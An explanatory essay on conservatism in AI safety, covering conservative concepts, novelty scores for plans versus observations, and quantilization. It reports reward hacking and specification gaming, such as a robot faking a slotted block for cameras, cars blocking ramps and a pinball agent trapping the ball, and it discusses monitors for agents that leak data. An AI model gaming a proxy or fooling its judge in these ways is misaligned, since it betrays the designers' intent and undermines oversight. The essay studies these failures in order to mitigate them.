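# Judging the novelty of plans and predicted outcomes instead of observations

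## Observations, actions, trajectories and outcomes as things to be cautious about

In AI safety, conservatism means having an AI system prefer options that resemble those people already know or have approved, even if this lowers performance somewhat. It applies most to systems that learn their goals from examples. Engineers often cannot specify what they want in code, so they collect examples of success and failure and train a classifier, a program that sorts new cases into one class or the other. *PAKT* (Johannsmeier and Narang, 2026) gave a robot arm its goal this way for tasks such as inserting memory modules into a computer. The arm received a reward of 1 whenever the classifier estimated from the robot's observations that the probability of success was above 0.85, and 0 otherwise.

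Such a classifier is most reliable on cases like its examples, but a system that searches hard for a high score may end up far from all of them. *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2016) describes a system that learns to make screwdrivers from 10,000 screwdrivers and 10,000 other objects. The simplest rule that separates the two groups may also accept extremely tiny screwdrivers, which are cheaper to produce. The paper cites the computer scientist Stuart Russell's explanation that when a goal depends on only k of n variables, an optimiser will often push the remaining ones to extreme values, and people may care about one of those. Staying near the examples would rule out the tiny screwdrivers, but if the concept covered only the 10,000 scanned screwdrivers, the system couldn't make another.

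### The burrito problem

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, developed the idea in *Conservative concept boundary*, an entry on the explanatory website Arbital. In its opening puzzle, a teacher accepts 3, 5, 13 and 19 as members of a category and rejects 4, 14 and 28. The rule "all odd numbers" fits these examples, but it also includes −1 and astronomically large numbers. "All odd numbers between 3 and 19" fits too and includes far fewer numbers. A conservative concept, like the second rule, is fairly simple and classifies as few things as possible as positive.

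The burrito problem is to get an AI to make a real burrito that is safe to eat. Suppose people show it five burritos and five other things. If none of the other things contains botulinum toxin, nothing in the examples requires the simplest rule to exclude it. Adding a burrito poisoned with botulinum to the negative examples may exclude that toxin but not ricin or radioactive iodine. People can only add examples of dangers they have thought of. Yudkowsky hopes that a narrow concept will rely largely on the positive examples, which happen not to be poisonous, to exclude such dangers, while still allowing a sixth burrito that is not a molecular copy of the other five.

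Conservative planning restricts how a system makes a burrito, separately from the concept that determines which things count as burritos. A conservative planner buys ingredients and cooks them rather than building nanomachinery to assemble a burrito, even if the machinery's product would count as one. Yudkowsky also gives the example of a video game in which an AI could fly but moves a box across the room on the ground, because it has watched human players run around. A system might also flag an unusual step for a person to check instead of avoiding it.

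Conservative concepts may not need special machinery. In the comments under Arbital's *Open subproblems in aligning a Task-based AGI*, one commenter suggests keeping a probability distribution over what "burrito" might mean and making whatever is most probably a burrito. Another replies that if the positive examples are fresh burritos and the negative ones are stale, maximising this probability might push the product beyond all the examples along whatever dimension separates fresh from stale. The second commenter grants that a rich enough mix of hypotheses might turn out to be conservative in practice. Yudkowsky does not treat a narrow concept as safe by itself, because a strong enough search could still find a dangerous item inside the boundary.

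The boundary can't go around images either, because two burritos can look identical to a camera when only one is poisonous. Yudkowsky would draw it around the causes of the sensory data, as the AI models them. Arbital's *Identifying causal goal concepts from sensory data* gives an example involving strawberries, in which a system whose goal concerns an arrangement of pixels could meet it by holding a picture up to its own webcam. Something similar happened with a real robot, according to a story that Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, heard from the roboticist Chelsea Finn and relays on the open-subproblems page. Her team showed a robot how to put a block into a slot (Christiano was fairly sure it was a block), trained it to recognise success, and had it reproduce what it recognised. The robot held the block far from the slot, in a position where it looked slotted to the cameras. Adding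 data on the positions of the robot's joints apparently fixed the problem.

A goal about causes still doesn't specify which cause is meant. In Arbital's *Look where I'm pointing, not at my finger*, a person presses a button on seeing a strawberry on a pedestal. The person's belief that there is a strawberry explains the presses at least as well as the strawberry itself does, and a convincing plastic strawberry would produce the same belief. A conservative plan, such as buying the same brand of strawberries from the same supermarket as in the examples, can help despite this ambiguity because it produces both a real strawberry and the belief that there is one.

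### World models and novelty scores

Judging causes requires some description of the world that produces the sensor readings. *From World Models to World Action Models* (Zhang, Zeng and Zhang, 2026) distinguishes the world state from the observation. The world state is the task-relevant condition of the robot, the objects and their surroundings, and the observation is what cameras and other sensors deliver. A world model predicts how either will change under a candidate action.

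Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026), in *stable-worldmodel*, describe the usual design as two components. An encoder turns an observation into a latent state, a list of numbers that condenses the image and should keep whatever matters for the task. A predictor P then computes the next latent state from the current one and an action:

s(t+1) = P(s(t), a(t))

A planner can apply P repeatedly to predict the results of a long sequence of actions without moving the robot. It can add up the penalties for each sequence and search for the one with the lowest total. The robot carries out the first few actions of that sequence, takes a new observation and plans again. Here, a plan is a sequence of actions under consideration, its trajectory is the states and actions that follow from it, and its outcome is the state of the world it brings about.

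Some methods also use a base policy, which is a trusted source of ordinary behaviour, such as a model of what people do in the same situation. One such proposal, as described on the Alignment Forum (a site for alignment research), selects fairly effective actions from a distribution of human-like ones.

A novelty score measures how much something differs from reference data. *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling* (2026) gives the general form for a robot at work. A function f takes a recent stretch w of observations and actions, and a larger f(w) means a greater departure from normal execution. An alarm goes off when f(w) exceeds a threshold calibrated on successful runs. The function could equally take a single image, an action or a predicted state, and the choice of input matters a good deal.

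Images are the easiest to score for novelty. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras et al., 2025) fixes one neural network with random weights and trains another to copy its outputs on observations from successful runs. The novelty score is the difference between the two networks' outputs, which is larger on unfamiliar observations. The robot can often cope with an unfamiliar image, so the method raises an alarm only when the robot's proposed actions are also highly uncertain. This uncertainty measures the robot's indecision rather than the novelty of its actions. An action's novelty could instead be measured by its rarity under a base policy, −log p(a | s), where p(a | s) is the probability that the base policy takes action a in situation s.

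Ordinary actions can add up to an odd trajectory. Taking meat out of the fridge, waiting and frying it are each normal, but the sequence is odd if the wait lasts two days. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Foresight*, observe that an object resting on a table is expected before a grasp, a sign of failure after a command to lift it, and correct after a command to put it down. On real robots, a version of their detector that judged each moment separately scored 0.50 to 0.59, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A version that processed the whole sequence scored 0.87 to 0.93 in three of four settings. Their score is a learned estimate of failure, trained on labelled runs, so these results bear more on what to judge than on novelty itself. *Trajectory Guard* (2026) reports that, for AI agents built on language models, outlier detectors did poorly when they worked from the average of an agent's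 steps, because averaging diluted the odd ones.

A predicted outcome can be scored before the robot moves. Jing and Boularias (2025), in *Bounding Distributional Shifts in World Modeling through Novelty Detection*, train an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it, on the same data as the world model. It reconstructs unfamiliar latent states badly, and the error serves as the novelty score. The planner minimises

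L = L_goal + w · Σ L_novelty(z_i)

where L_goal is the distance between the final predicted state and the goal, the sum runs over every predicted state z_i, and w sets the strength of the caution. In a simulated cloth-handling task, the best setting cut the final distance from the goal from 9.2 to 5.4, averaged over only five scenes.

How much predicting outcomes adds to judging the present is less clear. A scene can look normal when the proposed action is about to ruin it, so *ReAP* (Liu, Qing and colleagues, 2026) compares a detector that judges the current image with a predictor that judges the expected result of the next actions. Both use a learned risk score, not a novelty score. With one robot policy, the predictor first raised an alarm on average 41% of the way through a failed run, compared with 45% for the detector (counting a missed failure as 100%). With another policy, both averaged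 about 46%. Raising an alarm when either one fired lowered the average to 33% for the first policy and 40% for the second.

### Four plans for a kitchen robot

Suppose a kitchen robot has records of many burritos that a person cooked and a household ate happily. The records include camera footage, the actions taken and the finished food. Asked for another burrito, the robot considers four plans:

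- A: buy the usual ingredients and cook them in the usual way.
- B: take the same steps, but with a tin whose contents have spoiled and look normal on camera.
- C: order from a supplier absent from the records, receive ingredients that look the same as ever, and cook an ordinary burrito.
- D: synthesise a burrito with machinery nobody in the household has used before.

| Plan | Observation | Action | Trajectory | Predicted outcome |
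|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: usual cooking | No flag | No flag | No flag | No flag |
| B: spoiled tin | No flag | No flag | Only if the world model infers the spoilage | Only if the world model infers the spoilage |
| C: new supplier | No flag | Flag | Flag | No flag |
| D: new machinery | Flag, once the machine is in view | Flag | Flag | Only if the outcome includes more than the burrito |

Plan B is the most dangerous of the four relative to its size, and no score can detect the danger from the camera alone. The world model would need other evidence, such as the tin's date of purchase. Plan C is flagged for its route but not for its result, and whether that flag is a useful warning or a nuisance is part of the dispute over whether to score plans at all. Plan D's score depends largely on how much the outcome includes. A score that covers only the food on the plate may flag nothing, while one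 that covers the kitchen would register the machine and its waste.

The entries also depend on the level of description. If the action score were computed from motor commands, ordering from a new supplier would be the same few taps on a screen as ordering from the old one, and plan C would pass.

### A wrong prediction, or a goal that does not apply

The first of two reasons to avoid the unfamiliar is that the prediction may be wrong. In plan B, the world model predicts a wholesome burrito, but the household gets food poisoning. Plan D carries the same risk on a larger scale, since the model has no data on the machine. Jing and Boularias designed their penalty for this problem. A planner that tries thousands of action sequences will reach regions the training data never covered, where errors can make a forecast look excellent.

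The other reason is that the learned goal may not apply to what the model correctly predicts. Even if the kitchen robot had a perfect simulator and could forecast the product of plan D down to the molecule, its idea of a good burrito would still come from food that people cooked, and those examples may not settle whether the synthetic one is any good. Taylor and colleagues illustrate this with an old parable about an army's neural network that seemed to tell Soviet tanks from American ones. The network had actually learned to detect brightness, because all the Soviet tanks were photographed on sunny days and all the American ones under cloud. A better model of physics would not have helped it classify a Soviet tank photographed in the rain.

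*CriticHack* (Luo, Xu et al., 2026) trained a simulated robot to open the middle one of several drawers, with rewards from Robometer, a learned model that scores how well images of a robot's performance match an instruction. Success rose by 10.2 percentage points, but failures in which the robot opened a different drawer rose by 10.9 points. When the reward came from the simulator's record of task completion instead, success rose by 13.9 points and wrong-drawer failures hardly changed. On a physical arm, training with Robometer raised wrong-drawer failures from 8.3% to 24.2% of trials. Robometer scored executions that had already happened, so the failures did not come from a wrong forecast. Opening the wrong drawer was also not new to the robot, which had done so in 14.1% of simulated runs before this training.

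That last figure shows why a novelty score needs a stated reference set. The natural reference for caution about predictions is everything the world model trained on, including failures. Jing and Boularias used data from random motions, which no one had approved as good. Caution about the goal requires a reference set of examples that people endorsed. Otherwise, if a kitchen robot's world model trained on footage of burnt burritos, it could predict another burnt burrito very well, and a score based on that footage would rate the outcome as familiar.

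## Why the novelty of a plan may matter more than the novelty of what is seen

In the kitchen example, a novelty alarm on the camera would miss plan B's spoiled tin and would react to plan D's machine only once it stood in the kitchen. The case for scoring plans instead has four premises:

1. Different states of the world can produce the same observation.
2. A strange observation arrives after the act that caused it, whereas a planner can score a plan before acting.
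3. A system that searches for high scores tends to find options absent from its examples.
4. Familiar means and ends are less likely to violate wishes that nobody stated.

All four are plausible. The harder questions are what counts as novel, and whether novelty needs special treatment once a system can check its results.

### Different states can look the same

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) uses a small simulated garden in which a robot waters tomatoes. When the robot stands in a sprinkler, all the tomatoes appear watered, and a badly written reward function rewards it for standing there. A novelty score on the robot's observations could stay low, because watered tomatoes are an ordinary sight.

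This rules out relying on the camera alone, but it doesn't show that scoring plans would work better. A world model starts from the same images, so unless it has other evidence about the tin, plan B's novelty score is as low as the score for the images themselves.

### Plans come before their consequences

Some harm can't be undone. *SafetyDrift* (Dhodapkar and Pishori, 2026) studies AI agents that handle files and email, and violations are irreversible in its model because nobody can unsend an email. With plan D, a camera alarm may sound only after the machine's waste is on the floor, but a planner can score the plan's novelty before ordering the machine.

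Checking before acting reduces harm. *Can Benign Skills Induce Misaligned Behavior in LLM Agents?* (2026) studied agents that reuse procedures learned from harmless tasks. When a request was harmful, these procedures led the agents to carry out more unsafe actions. Checks before execution reduced the violations and preserved the procedures' benefits. But such checks need to assess whether an action is acceptable given the request. A novelty score might have allowed all the unsafe actions because the procedures were familiar.

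A forecast is also limited to what the planner knows at the time. *IS-Bench* (Lu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a robot that has to put an apple on a plate. The plate is in a closed cabinet, and the robot sees that it is stained only after opening the door. A score computed at the start could not have accounted for the stain, so the planner has to rescore the rest of the plan as new observations come in.

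An agent also has to consider what happens after its own last action. *HomeLoop* (2026), a simulated home for testing robots, evaluates its smoke-alarm and water-leak tasks at a fixed later time. Otherwise an agent could stop while a pan was still heating and pass before it caught fire.

### Search leads away from the examples

Laidlaw and colleagues mainly study what happens when a system optimises a proxy, a reward that stands in for what the designers want. They count a proxy as reasonable if it correlates with the true reward across the states and actions of a base policy. In their traffic simulator, the true goal is short commutes and the proxy is average speed, and the two correlate when humans drive. Autonomous cars trained to maximise average speed learned to block the on-ramps, which kept the highway fast but left the cars on the ramps waiting indefinitely. Human drivers hardly ever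 stop on a ramp permanently, so the problem had not shown up in ordinary driving.

The same pattern appeared in simulations of pandemic policy and insulin dosing, in the tomato garden and in chatbot training. Each time, optimising the proxy left the true reward below what the base policy achieved. In the insulin simulation, the proxy mainly rewarded saving money on insulin, and a policy that gave only slightly less insulin than the base policy produced glucose levels far outside the healthy range. The novelty was therefore much clearer in the patient's condition than in the individual doses.

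Their remedy is to have the system maximise

J(π) − λ · √χ²(μ_π ‖ μ_base)

where J(π) is the proxy reward earned by policy π, μ gives how often a policy visits each state and takes each action there, and λ sets the strength of the caution. The χ² term is the average of μ_π/μ_base − 1 over everything the new policy does, so it grows quickly when the system spends time where the base policy almost never goes. They compared this penalty with versions that covered only actions or only states. The table gives the true reward (higher is better) at the best strength for each version. A designer who didn't know the true reward couldn't pick the strength that way.

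| What stays near the base policy | Traffic (thousands) | Pandemic | Insulin (thousands) | Tomato garden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 2.35 |
| Actions | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 | 6.24 |
| States | −2.18 | −10.68 | −54.7 | 9.07 |
| States and actions | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | 9.17 |
| Base policy itself | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 5.86 |
| Nothing, but trained on the true reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | 8.54 |

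Caution about states improved on the base policy in the pandemic and insulin simulations, while caution about actions did not. But in traffic, caution about states alone did worse than caution about actions, and combining the two did best. This suggests judging a policy mainly by the states it leads to, while still considering its actions. The results don't show the effect of errors in a world model, because the policies actually reached these states in the simulators.

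A kitchen robot that compares thousands of plans to find the cheapest acceptable burrito may well choose something like plan D, since nothing in particular favors plan A.

### Familiar means and ends carry unstated wishes

Nobody had written down the rule that a car shouldn't wait on a ramp forever, but drivers follow it, so a record of ordinary driving contains it. Records of home cooking likewise contain many rules that people would never think to tell a robot, such as leaving the kitchen usable. Plan A benefits from all of this unstated knowledge, and plan C benefits from most of it because only the supplier has changed, but plan D benefits from very little.

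Arbital gives a more extreme case, in which an AI has the task of painting cars pink and a faulty rule against large side effects. The rule might fail to block a plan to turn all matter within reach into pink cars. But the plan would include unprecedented steps, such as taking stars apart for material, which a conservative planner would not take automatically.

Plan B is the exception. Following people's habits protects their wishes only in the circumstances where they formed those habits. The robot follows the household's habits exactly, but those habits don't include checking the tin, because the household's tins had always been fresh.

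### When to check the input anyway

Some surprises come from changes the robot didn't make, as when someone moves the stove while the robot is at the shop. Römer and colleagues tested their failure predictor on such changes, including blocks of a new size and a chair in a new position. The novelty of the observations alone gave an average accuracy of 0.67, where 0.5 is chance. The uncertainty of the robot's actions alone gave 0.74, and requiring both signals to predict a failure gave 0.78.

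However, the observation score was the fastest of the three, raising its correct alarms 18% of the way through the allotted time on average, compared with 25% for the action score and 30% for the combination. In the most sensitive setting, raising an alarm whenever either score was high caught every failure but also triggered alarms in 95% of successful runs. A check on observations is therefore useful where a false alarm does little harm, for instance if the robot only pauses, but it is a poor choice for vetoing plans.

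An input check can also guard against errors in the plan score. If a camera image is unlike anything in the encoder's training data, the latent state may be wrong, and so may every forecast computed from it.

### Novelty is not harm, and familiarity is not safety

Plan C is new and harmless. Defenders of conservatism can accept this, since the score is supposed to identify plans that go beyond what has been approved before, and one approval from the household would make the new supplier familiar. But waiting for approval causes a delay, which sometimes isn't worthwhile at any level of caution.

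*Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) tested this in small grid worlds with three policies: a safe one, one that exploits a flaw in the reward, and one trained on the true reward. Write J for a policy's observed reward and D for its distance from the safe policy. A penalty of strength λ picks the good policy only if

J_good − λD_good > J_safe and J_good − λD_good > J_exploit − λD_exploit

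The penalty's weight, λ, must be low enough for the improvement to beat keeping the old behaviour and high enough for the exploit to lose. In many cases no λ met both conditions. This qualifies the successes of Laidlaw and colleagues, whose penalty has the same general form. If a real improvement takes the system about as far from its old behaviour as the exploit does, the two can't be distinguished by distance.

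Familiar things can be dangerous too, as an example from Arbital unintentionally shows. In it, a conservative planner that must make people smile uses existing drugs like heroin instead of inventing new ones. Whether a conservative planner would do this depends on the reference set, which under Arbital's shorter definition can be either plans that people have approved or events that already occur in the environment. Heroin use already occurs, but few people would count it among approved plans. Restricting the reference set to approved plans therefore handles this example, but not plan B, which matches an approved plan in everything the robot can see.

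### Steps, trajectories and end states

Familiar steps can also lead to an unprecedented result. In one task that Dhodapkar and Pishori describe, an agent has to summarise customer feedback and share it with the team. The agent searches the customer database, reads some emails, saves the data to a working file and sends a message containing the customers' raw data through an external email service.

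- **Judged by step**, the plan passes. Searching, reading, saving and sending are all things the agent does every day.
- **Judged by trajectory**, it fails, because sensitive data followed by an external message is a combination that approved runs don't contain.
- **Judged by end state**, the verdict depends on what the state includes. The team has its summary and the files are intact, so a check of the task's goal passes. A check that also covers who now holds the data fails.

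The end state can mislead even when it includes everything relevant. In the apple task of Lu and colleagues, a robot could put the apple on the stained plate, then wipe the plate, and still end with the apple on a clean plate. Only a check before the robot places the apple would catch the mistake.

*HomeLoop* uses temporal logic, a notation for statements about sequences, to distinguish checks of the end state from checks of the whole trajectory. Here p is a condition such as "the stove is off", F means "at some step" and G means "at every step". A check of the end state is F(last ∧ p), meaning that p holds at the last step. A check of the whole trajectory can be Gp, or ¬Fp if p must never happen. The email leak requires ¬F(customer data goes outside), which fails once the message is sent, even if the leak is later cleaned up.

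*PASTABench* (2026) points out that trajectory checks often come too late to help, because people usually apply them to finished runs. A planner with a world model can apply them to a predicted trajectory instead.

It is uncertain how much better trajectory checks work. Dhodapkar and Pishori compared several monitors on 72 runs of a language-model agent. A language model that judged each step with no memory of earlier ones caught 52.6% of violations and wrongly flagged 38.2% of safe runs. When shown the last three actions, it caught 57.9% and wrongly flagged 47.1%. Their own monitor tracks the most sensitive data the agent has read, the most powerful tool it has used and whether its actions are reversible. This monitor caught 94.7% and wrongly flagged 11.8%.

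But that monitor also had access to the type of task the agent was doing, which may explain most of its success. In the full set of 357 runs, a rule that flagged every data-handling and research task from the start, without using the trajectory, would have caught 180 of the 186 violating runs (97%) and wrongly flagged 20 of the 171 others (12%). Those rates are about as good as the monitor's.

Being good at judging steps doesn't make a system good at planning, either. *CAPSafe* (Farag, Stoyanchev and colleagues, 2026) gave nine language models full written descriptions of household scenes, including which potato had expired. Gemini 3 Pro recognised 99.2% of unsafe actions, but only 78% of its plans completed the task safely, and no other model reached 65%. The two figures are compatible because a scene contained 12 potential hazards on average. A planner that handled each hazard correctly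 98% of the time would handle all 12 correctly only about 78% of the time (0.98¹²), if its errors were independent.

### Every plan is new in enough detail

No two burritos are ever made in exactly the same way, so a sufficiently detailed description makes every plan unprecedented. A vague enough one makes every plan routine. Suppose the kitchen robot's records cover 200 burritos, and its novelty score depends on how many of them match a plan:

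| Plan | "Get ingredients, prepare them, serve" | Supplier, equipment and age of ingredients | Every gram and every second |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: usual cooking | 200 | 120 | 0 |
| B: spoiled tin | 200 | 0 | 0 |
| C: new supplier | 200 | 0 | 0 |
| D: new machinery | 200 | 0 | 0 |

Only the middle description is useful, and the spoiled tin stands out in it only because someone thought to include the age of the ingredients. This is a problem for conservatism, which was attractive because people wouldn't have to think of every danger beforehand. They may not need to list the poisons, but they still need a description in which poisoned food looks different.

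Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, prove something similar for scores based on probability density, which measures how thickly the data cluster around a point. If an invertible function f relabels each point x, no information is lost, but in one dimension the density changes from p(x) to p(x)/|f′(x)|, so it falls where f spreads points apart and rises where f squeezes them together. Under mild conditions, one can choose f to give each point almost any density, even if p is known perfectly. Counts of discrete cases don't have this problem, but they depend on how someone sorted the cases into categories, as in the table.

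One solution is to divide the density of normal cases by the density of some alternative, because re-description changes both by the same factor. Le Lan and Dinh note that this requires a guess about what the anomalies look like. The penalty from Laidlaw and colleagues doesn't need that guess, because its ratio μ_π/μ_base compares where the new policy goes with where the base policy goes. In theory, the ratio doesn't depend on the choice of units and coordinates. But it still doesn't help with plan B if the description omits the tin's age.

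### Christiano's objection

The most basic objection is that novelty may not need special treatment. Christiano (2016), commenting on the burrito problem, distinguished two cases. In the first, designers hope that the AI will extend the concept "burrito" to new data as they intended, and he felt hopeless about this. In the second, they define a burrito as whatever some identification process would accept, given enough time. If people can actually run that process, the only remaining worry is that the AI makes mistakes.

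In this latter case, he argued, training should make the AI cautious. If the process rewards the AI for real burritos, and "definitely a burrito" is an easy concept to learn, then an AI that has learned it can earn a high reward by producing only definite burritos. Nobody has to build conservatism in, although studying it might help people understand what the AI does.

Yudkowsky thought this replaced the problem of generalising narrowly from sample burritos with the much harder one of defining an ideal test. He thought such a test might have to cover every poison that people could detect with enough computing power. He also asked whether Christiano was assuming a rating machine that the AI couldn't seize and couldn't fool with a poison unknown to its builders.

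Christiano answered that it depends on how powerful the judge must be. He thought it probably, though not certainly, needs to be only modestly more powerful than the burrito maker. In that case the approach is practical, because a judge that evaluates 1% of cases can use 50 times the maker's resources. He didn't think simply asking the judge about the finished burrito would work, and he said the biggest open problem for his approach was finding a strategy that lets the judge win. In comments on Arbital, he added that the judge's job is easier if it evaluates the steps of a plan before the AI takes them. So he too would have plans evaluated in advance, but for whether they are good rather than new.

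Some evidence supports his conditional claim. In three of the four simulations in the earlier table, systems trained directly on the true reward, with no penalty for novelty, did better than any cautious version. The drawer-opening robot described earlier likewise had hardly any more wrong-drawer failures when its reward came from the simulator's record of completion. But a simulator's record is about the best judge available. For chatbots, Laidlaw and colleagues used a larger learned reward model as the "true" reward, and they didn't train on it directly because they found that enough optimisation could exploit even this stronger judge, which is close to what Yudkowsky feared.

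Some of the kitchen plans are harder to judge than others. A laboratory test before dinner would be enough to judge plan B. For plan D, the judge would have to assess the machine, its waste and anything else the household might mind, which is nearly the whole problem of stating what people want. Christiano considered it an empirical question which of these difficulties learning could handle. In the same exchange on Arbital, Yudkowsky worried that the answer might not come until a mistake would be fatal.

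## Staying near familiar actions: quantilization over a base policy

Jessica Taylor, a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a cautious way to choose actions that needs neither a strong judge nor a novelty score. The system draws its options from a base policy, such as a model of what people do, and picks at random among those that do best on its stated goal. MIRI compared the result to a compromise between a human and a system that maximises the goal in *New paper*, its 2015 announcement of the work.

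An older idea, satisficing, is to accept any option that scores above a fixed level. One objection is that a satisficing system might build a second AI that maximises the score, since that would easily exceed the level. Taylor's quantilizer will rarely build such an AI if people rarely do.

### The definition and the limit on harm

Let p(a) be the probability that the base policy picks option a, and U(a) the option's expected score on the proxy goal. For a number q between 0 and 1, a q-quantilizer sorts the options from best to worst and goes down the list until it has covered a total base probability of q. It then picks from this top part at random, in proportion to p. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, defines the cut-off M as the lowest score that the base policy exceeds with probability at most q. The quantilizer's probabilities are then:

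- Q(a) = p(a)/q if U(a) > M
- Q(a) = whatever probability remains if U(a) = M
- Q(a) = 0 if U(a) < M

If several options tie at M, Carey orders them arbitrarily. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) instead divides the remainder among them in proportion to p.

Suppose the kitchen robot samples from an accurate model of the household's cook and ranks plans by price. Plan D, the new machinery, is cheapest, but the cook would never use it. The second cheapest is a burrito made with meat left out overnight, which the cook makes once in 1,000 dinners. The new supplier (plan C) accounts for 3.9% of dinners and the usual cooking (plan A) for 96%. The table shows the robot's probability of choosing each plan.

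| Plan, cheapest first | q = 1 | q = 0.1 | q = 0.01 | q = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D: new machinery | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Meat left out overnight | 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 100% |
| C: new supplier | 3.9% | 39% | 90% | 0 |
| A: usual cooking | 96% | 60% | 0 | 0 |

With q = 1, the robot imitates the cook. As q shrinks, it becomes an optimiser confined to things the cook might do. It never chooses plan D, however cheap, but it becomes increasingly likely to use the bad meat.

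No option becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it was under the base policy:

Q(a) ≤ p(a)/q

Options above the cut-off reach this limit exactly, those at the cut-off get no more than it, and those below get nothing. Now let c(a) be any cost that is never negative, including a cost that nobody has thought of. Multiplying both sides by c(a) and adding up over all options gives

Σ Q(a)c(a) ≤ (1/q) · Σ p(a)c(a)

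So the quantilizer's expected cost is at most 1/q times the base policy's. If one base plan in 10,000 is disastrous and q = 0.01, the chance of disaster is at most 0.0001/0.01, or 1%. It reaches 1% only if every disastrous plan ranks in the top 1%, and it is zero if none do.

The robot needs a world model to estimate U, but errors in the model change only the order of the list, and the derivation holds for any order. The 1% limit therefore holds even if the model predicts success for every action that would end in disaster. A penalty for model uncertainty gives no such guarantee, because it works only where the system detects that its predictions are unreliable.

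Taylor also proved that no method can achieve a higher expected score on the stated goal than quantilization while guaranteeing the same limit for every non-negative cost. Since the cost is unknown and might fall entirely on a single option, the limit must hold for each option separately. A quantilizer gets the highest expected score within that limit by giving the top option as much probability as the limit allows, then the next, until the probabilities add up to 1.

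Many methods instead add a bonus for ordinary actions, for example by maximising U(a) + λ log p(a), and take the highest-scoring action. Even if people take that action only once in a million times, the system takes it every time. Carey shows that when the actions form a continuum, the possible loss from such methods has no limit.

LessWrong's *Quantilization* index of posts includes a 2023 question about why quantilizers don't also skip the highest-scoring actions, where the proxy is most suspect. Sampling between the 85th and 95th percentiles instead of from the top 10%, for example, keeps the same worst-case limit but lowers the expected score. This can still be worthwhile if there is reason to think the proxy's errors grow quickly towards the top.

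### Choosing q

Carey splits true performance into an explicit reward U, which the designer wrote down, and an implicit reward I, which the designer left out. If I is never positive, and the base policy loses at most k through it on average, the quantilizer's expected performance is at least

E_Q[U] − k/q

A smaller q raises the average explicit score but also raises the bound on hidden loss, k/q. Suppose the base policy's scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and k = 0.02. The top fraction q then has an average score of 1 − q/2, so the guarantee is 1 − q/2 − 0.02/q. Imitation (q = 1) guarantees 0.48, and the best choice, q = 0.2, guarantees 0.8. At q = 0.02, the average explicit score is 0.99, but the guarantee falls just below zero. If k were 0.5 or more, imitation would have the best guarantee.

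Choosing q well therefore requires an estimate of k, the harm from everything the designer forgot to mention. People can estimate k from how often ordinary behaviour goes badly wrong, but this is hard for disasters too rare to appear in the records.

### A base policy that is safe in the present circumstances

The limit is a multiple of the harm the base policy would cause now, which may differ from the harm it caused when people recorded the examples. Plan B in the kitchen shows the problem. Suppose 60% of the cook's plans use a tin from the cupboard, and today the tin has spoiled. The base policy would now poison the household 60% of the time. With q = 0.1, the limit on the chance of poisoning is 0.6/0.1 = 6, which has no effect because a probability can't exceed 1. Setting q = 1 wouldn't help much, because the robot would imitate the base policy and still poison the household 60% of the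 time.

A real cook might smell the tin and throw it away. But a model trained to predict the cook's actions from camera images has no information about the smell, and in its records people always used the tins. The guarantee needs a policy that is safe given what the robot can observe, and a record of safe human behaviour doesn't establish that if the people observed more than the robot can.

Ordinary actions can also have new effects at a large scale. A million robots ordering from the same small supplier in the same minute may cause harm, even if each order is typical and would be harmless on its own.

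An inaccurate model of people causes a different problem. Suppose people do something disastrous one time in a million, but the model that imitates them samples it one time in 1,000. With q = 0.01, the limit on the probability of disaster is then 10%, instead of the 0.01% it would be with an accurate model. This limit holds however wrong the model that ranks the options is, but errors in the model that supplies them can raise it.

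### When the goal leaves out benefits

The limit assumes that the unstated part of the goal consists only of harms. Suppose the cook makes extra food for a housebound neighbour on half of all evenings, scored as +10, and the neighbour goes hungry on the others, scored as −10. The unstated effects of the cook's behaviour then average zero. A robot that ranks plans by price with q = 0.5 picks only from the cheaper half and never feeds the neighbour. Its unstated effects average −10, which is worse than the limit of 1/q times the cook's average, or zero.

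Measuring costs from the best case restores the limit but makes it weaker. Feeding the neighbour then costs 0 and not feeding them costs 20. The cook's average cost is 10, and the robot's is 20, exactly 1/q times as much. This method fails if the unstated benefits have no upper bound, because there is then no best case.

Carey works out which strategy has the best guarantee under different assumptions about the implicit reward:

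| Implicit reward | Best guarantee |
|---|---|
| Has an upper bound, but losses can be unlimited | Quantilization |
| Has a lower bound, but benefits can be unlimited | Full optimisation or pure imitation |
| Has no bound in either direction | Pure imitation |

In the last case, any departure from the base policy could increase some enormous harm or reduce some enormous benefit. MIRI likewise acknowledges in its announcement that quantilizers do badly where ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected utility. This could be common if small everyday choices have large long-term consequences. A narrow task with a short time horizon, such as making dinner, fits the assumption better than managing a company does.

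### Carey's experiments

Carey tested quantilization on three simulated tasks, giving the system a flawed proxy and a collection of human runs for each:

- **Mountain Car:** a car between two hills has to reach the finish quickly. The proxy rewarded being far to the right. Carey played the game 901 times to supply the demonstrations.
- **Hopper:** a one-legged robot has to move forward without falling. The proxy rewarded leaning forward at the ankle, which went with good performance when people controlled the robot. Carey and a student volunteer recorded 3,835 runs in about four hours.
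- **Video Pinball:** the proxy was the score in the game. True performance subtracted a penalty for trapping the ball between two bumpers, where it scores indefinitely. The 380 human runs came from a public dataset.

To build a quantilizer, Carey ranked the runs by the proxy and trained a neural network to imitate those in the top fraction q, with q between 0.01 and 0.5. Carey compared it with a network that imitated all the runs and with a reinforcement learning agent that maximised the proxy.

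The agents that maximised the proxy gamed it in all three tasks. The car stayed on the right-hand hill instead of finishing, the hopper leaned forward and fell over, and the pinball player trapped the ball. The quantilizers had better true performance than these agents in every task, but they did not consistently beat plain imitation. In Hopper, q = 0.01 was substantially better than imitation, while larger values of q made little difference. In Mountain Car and Video Pinball, the quantilizers were somewhat worse than imitation.

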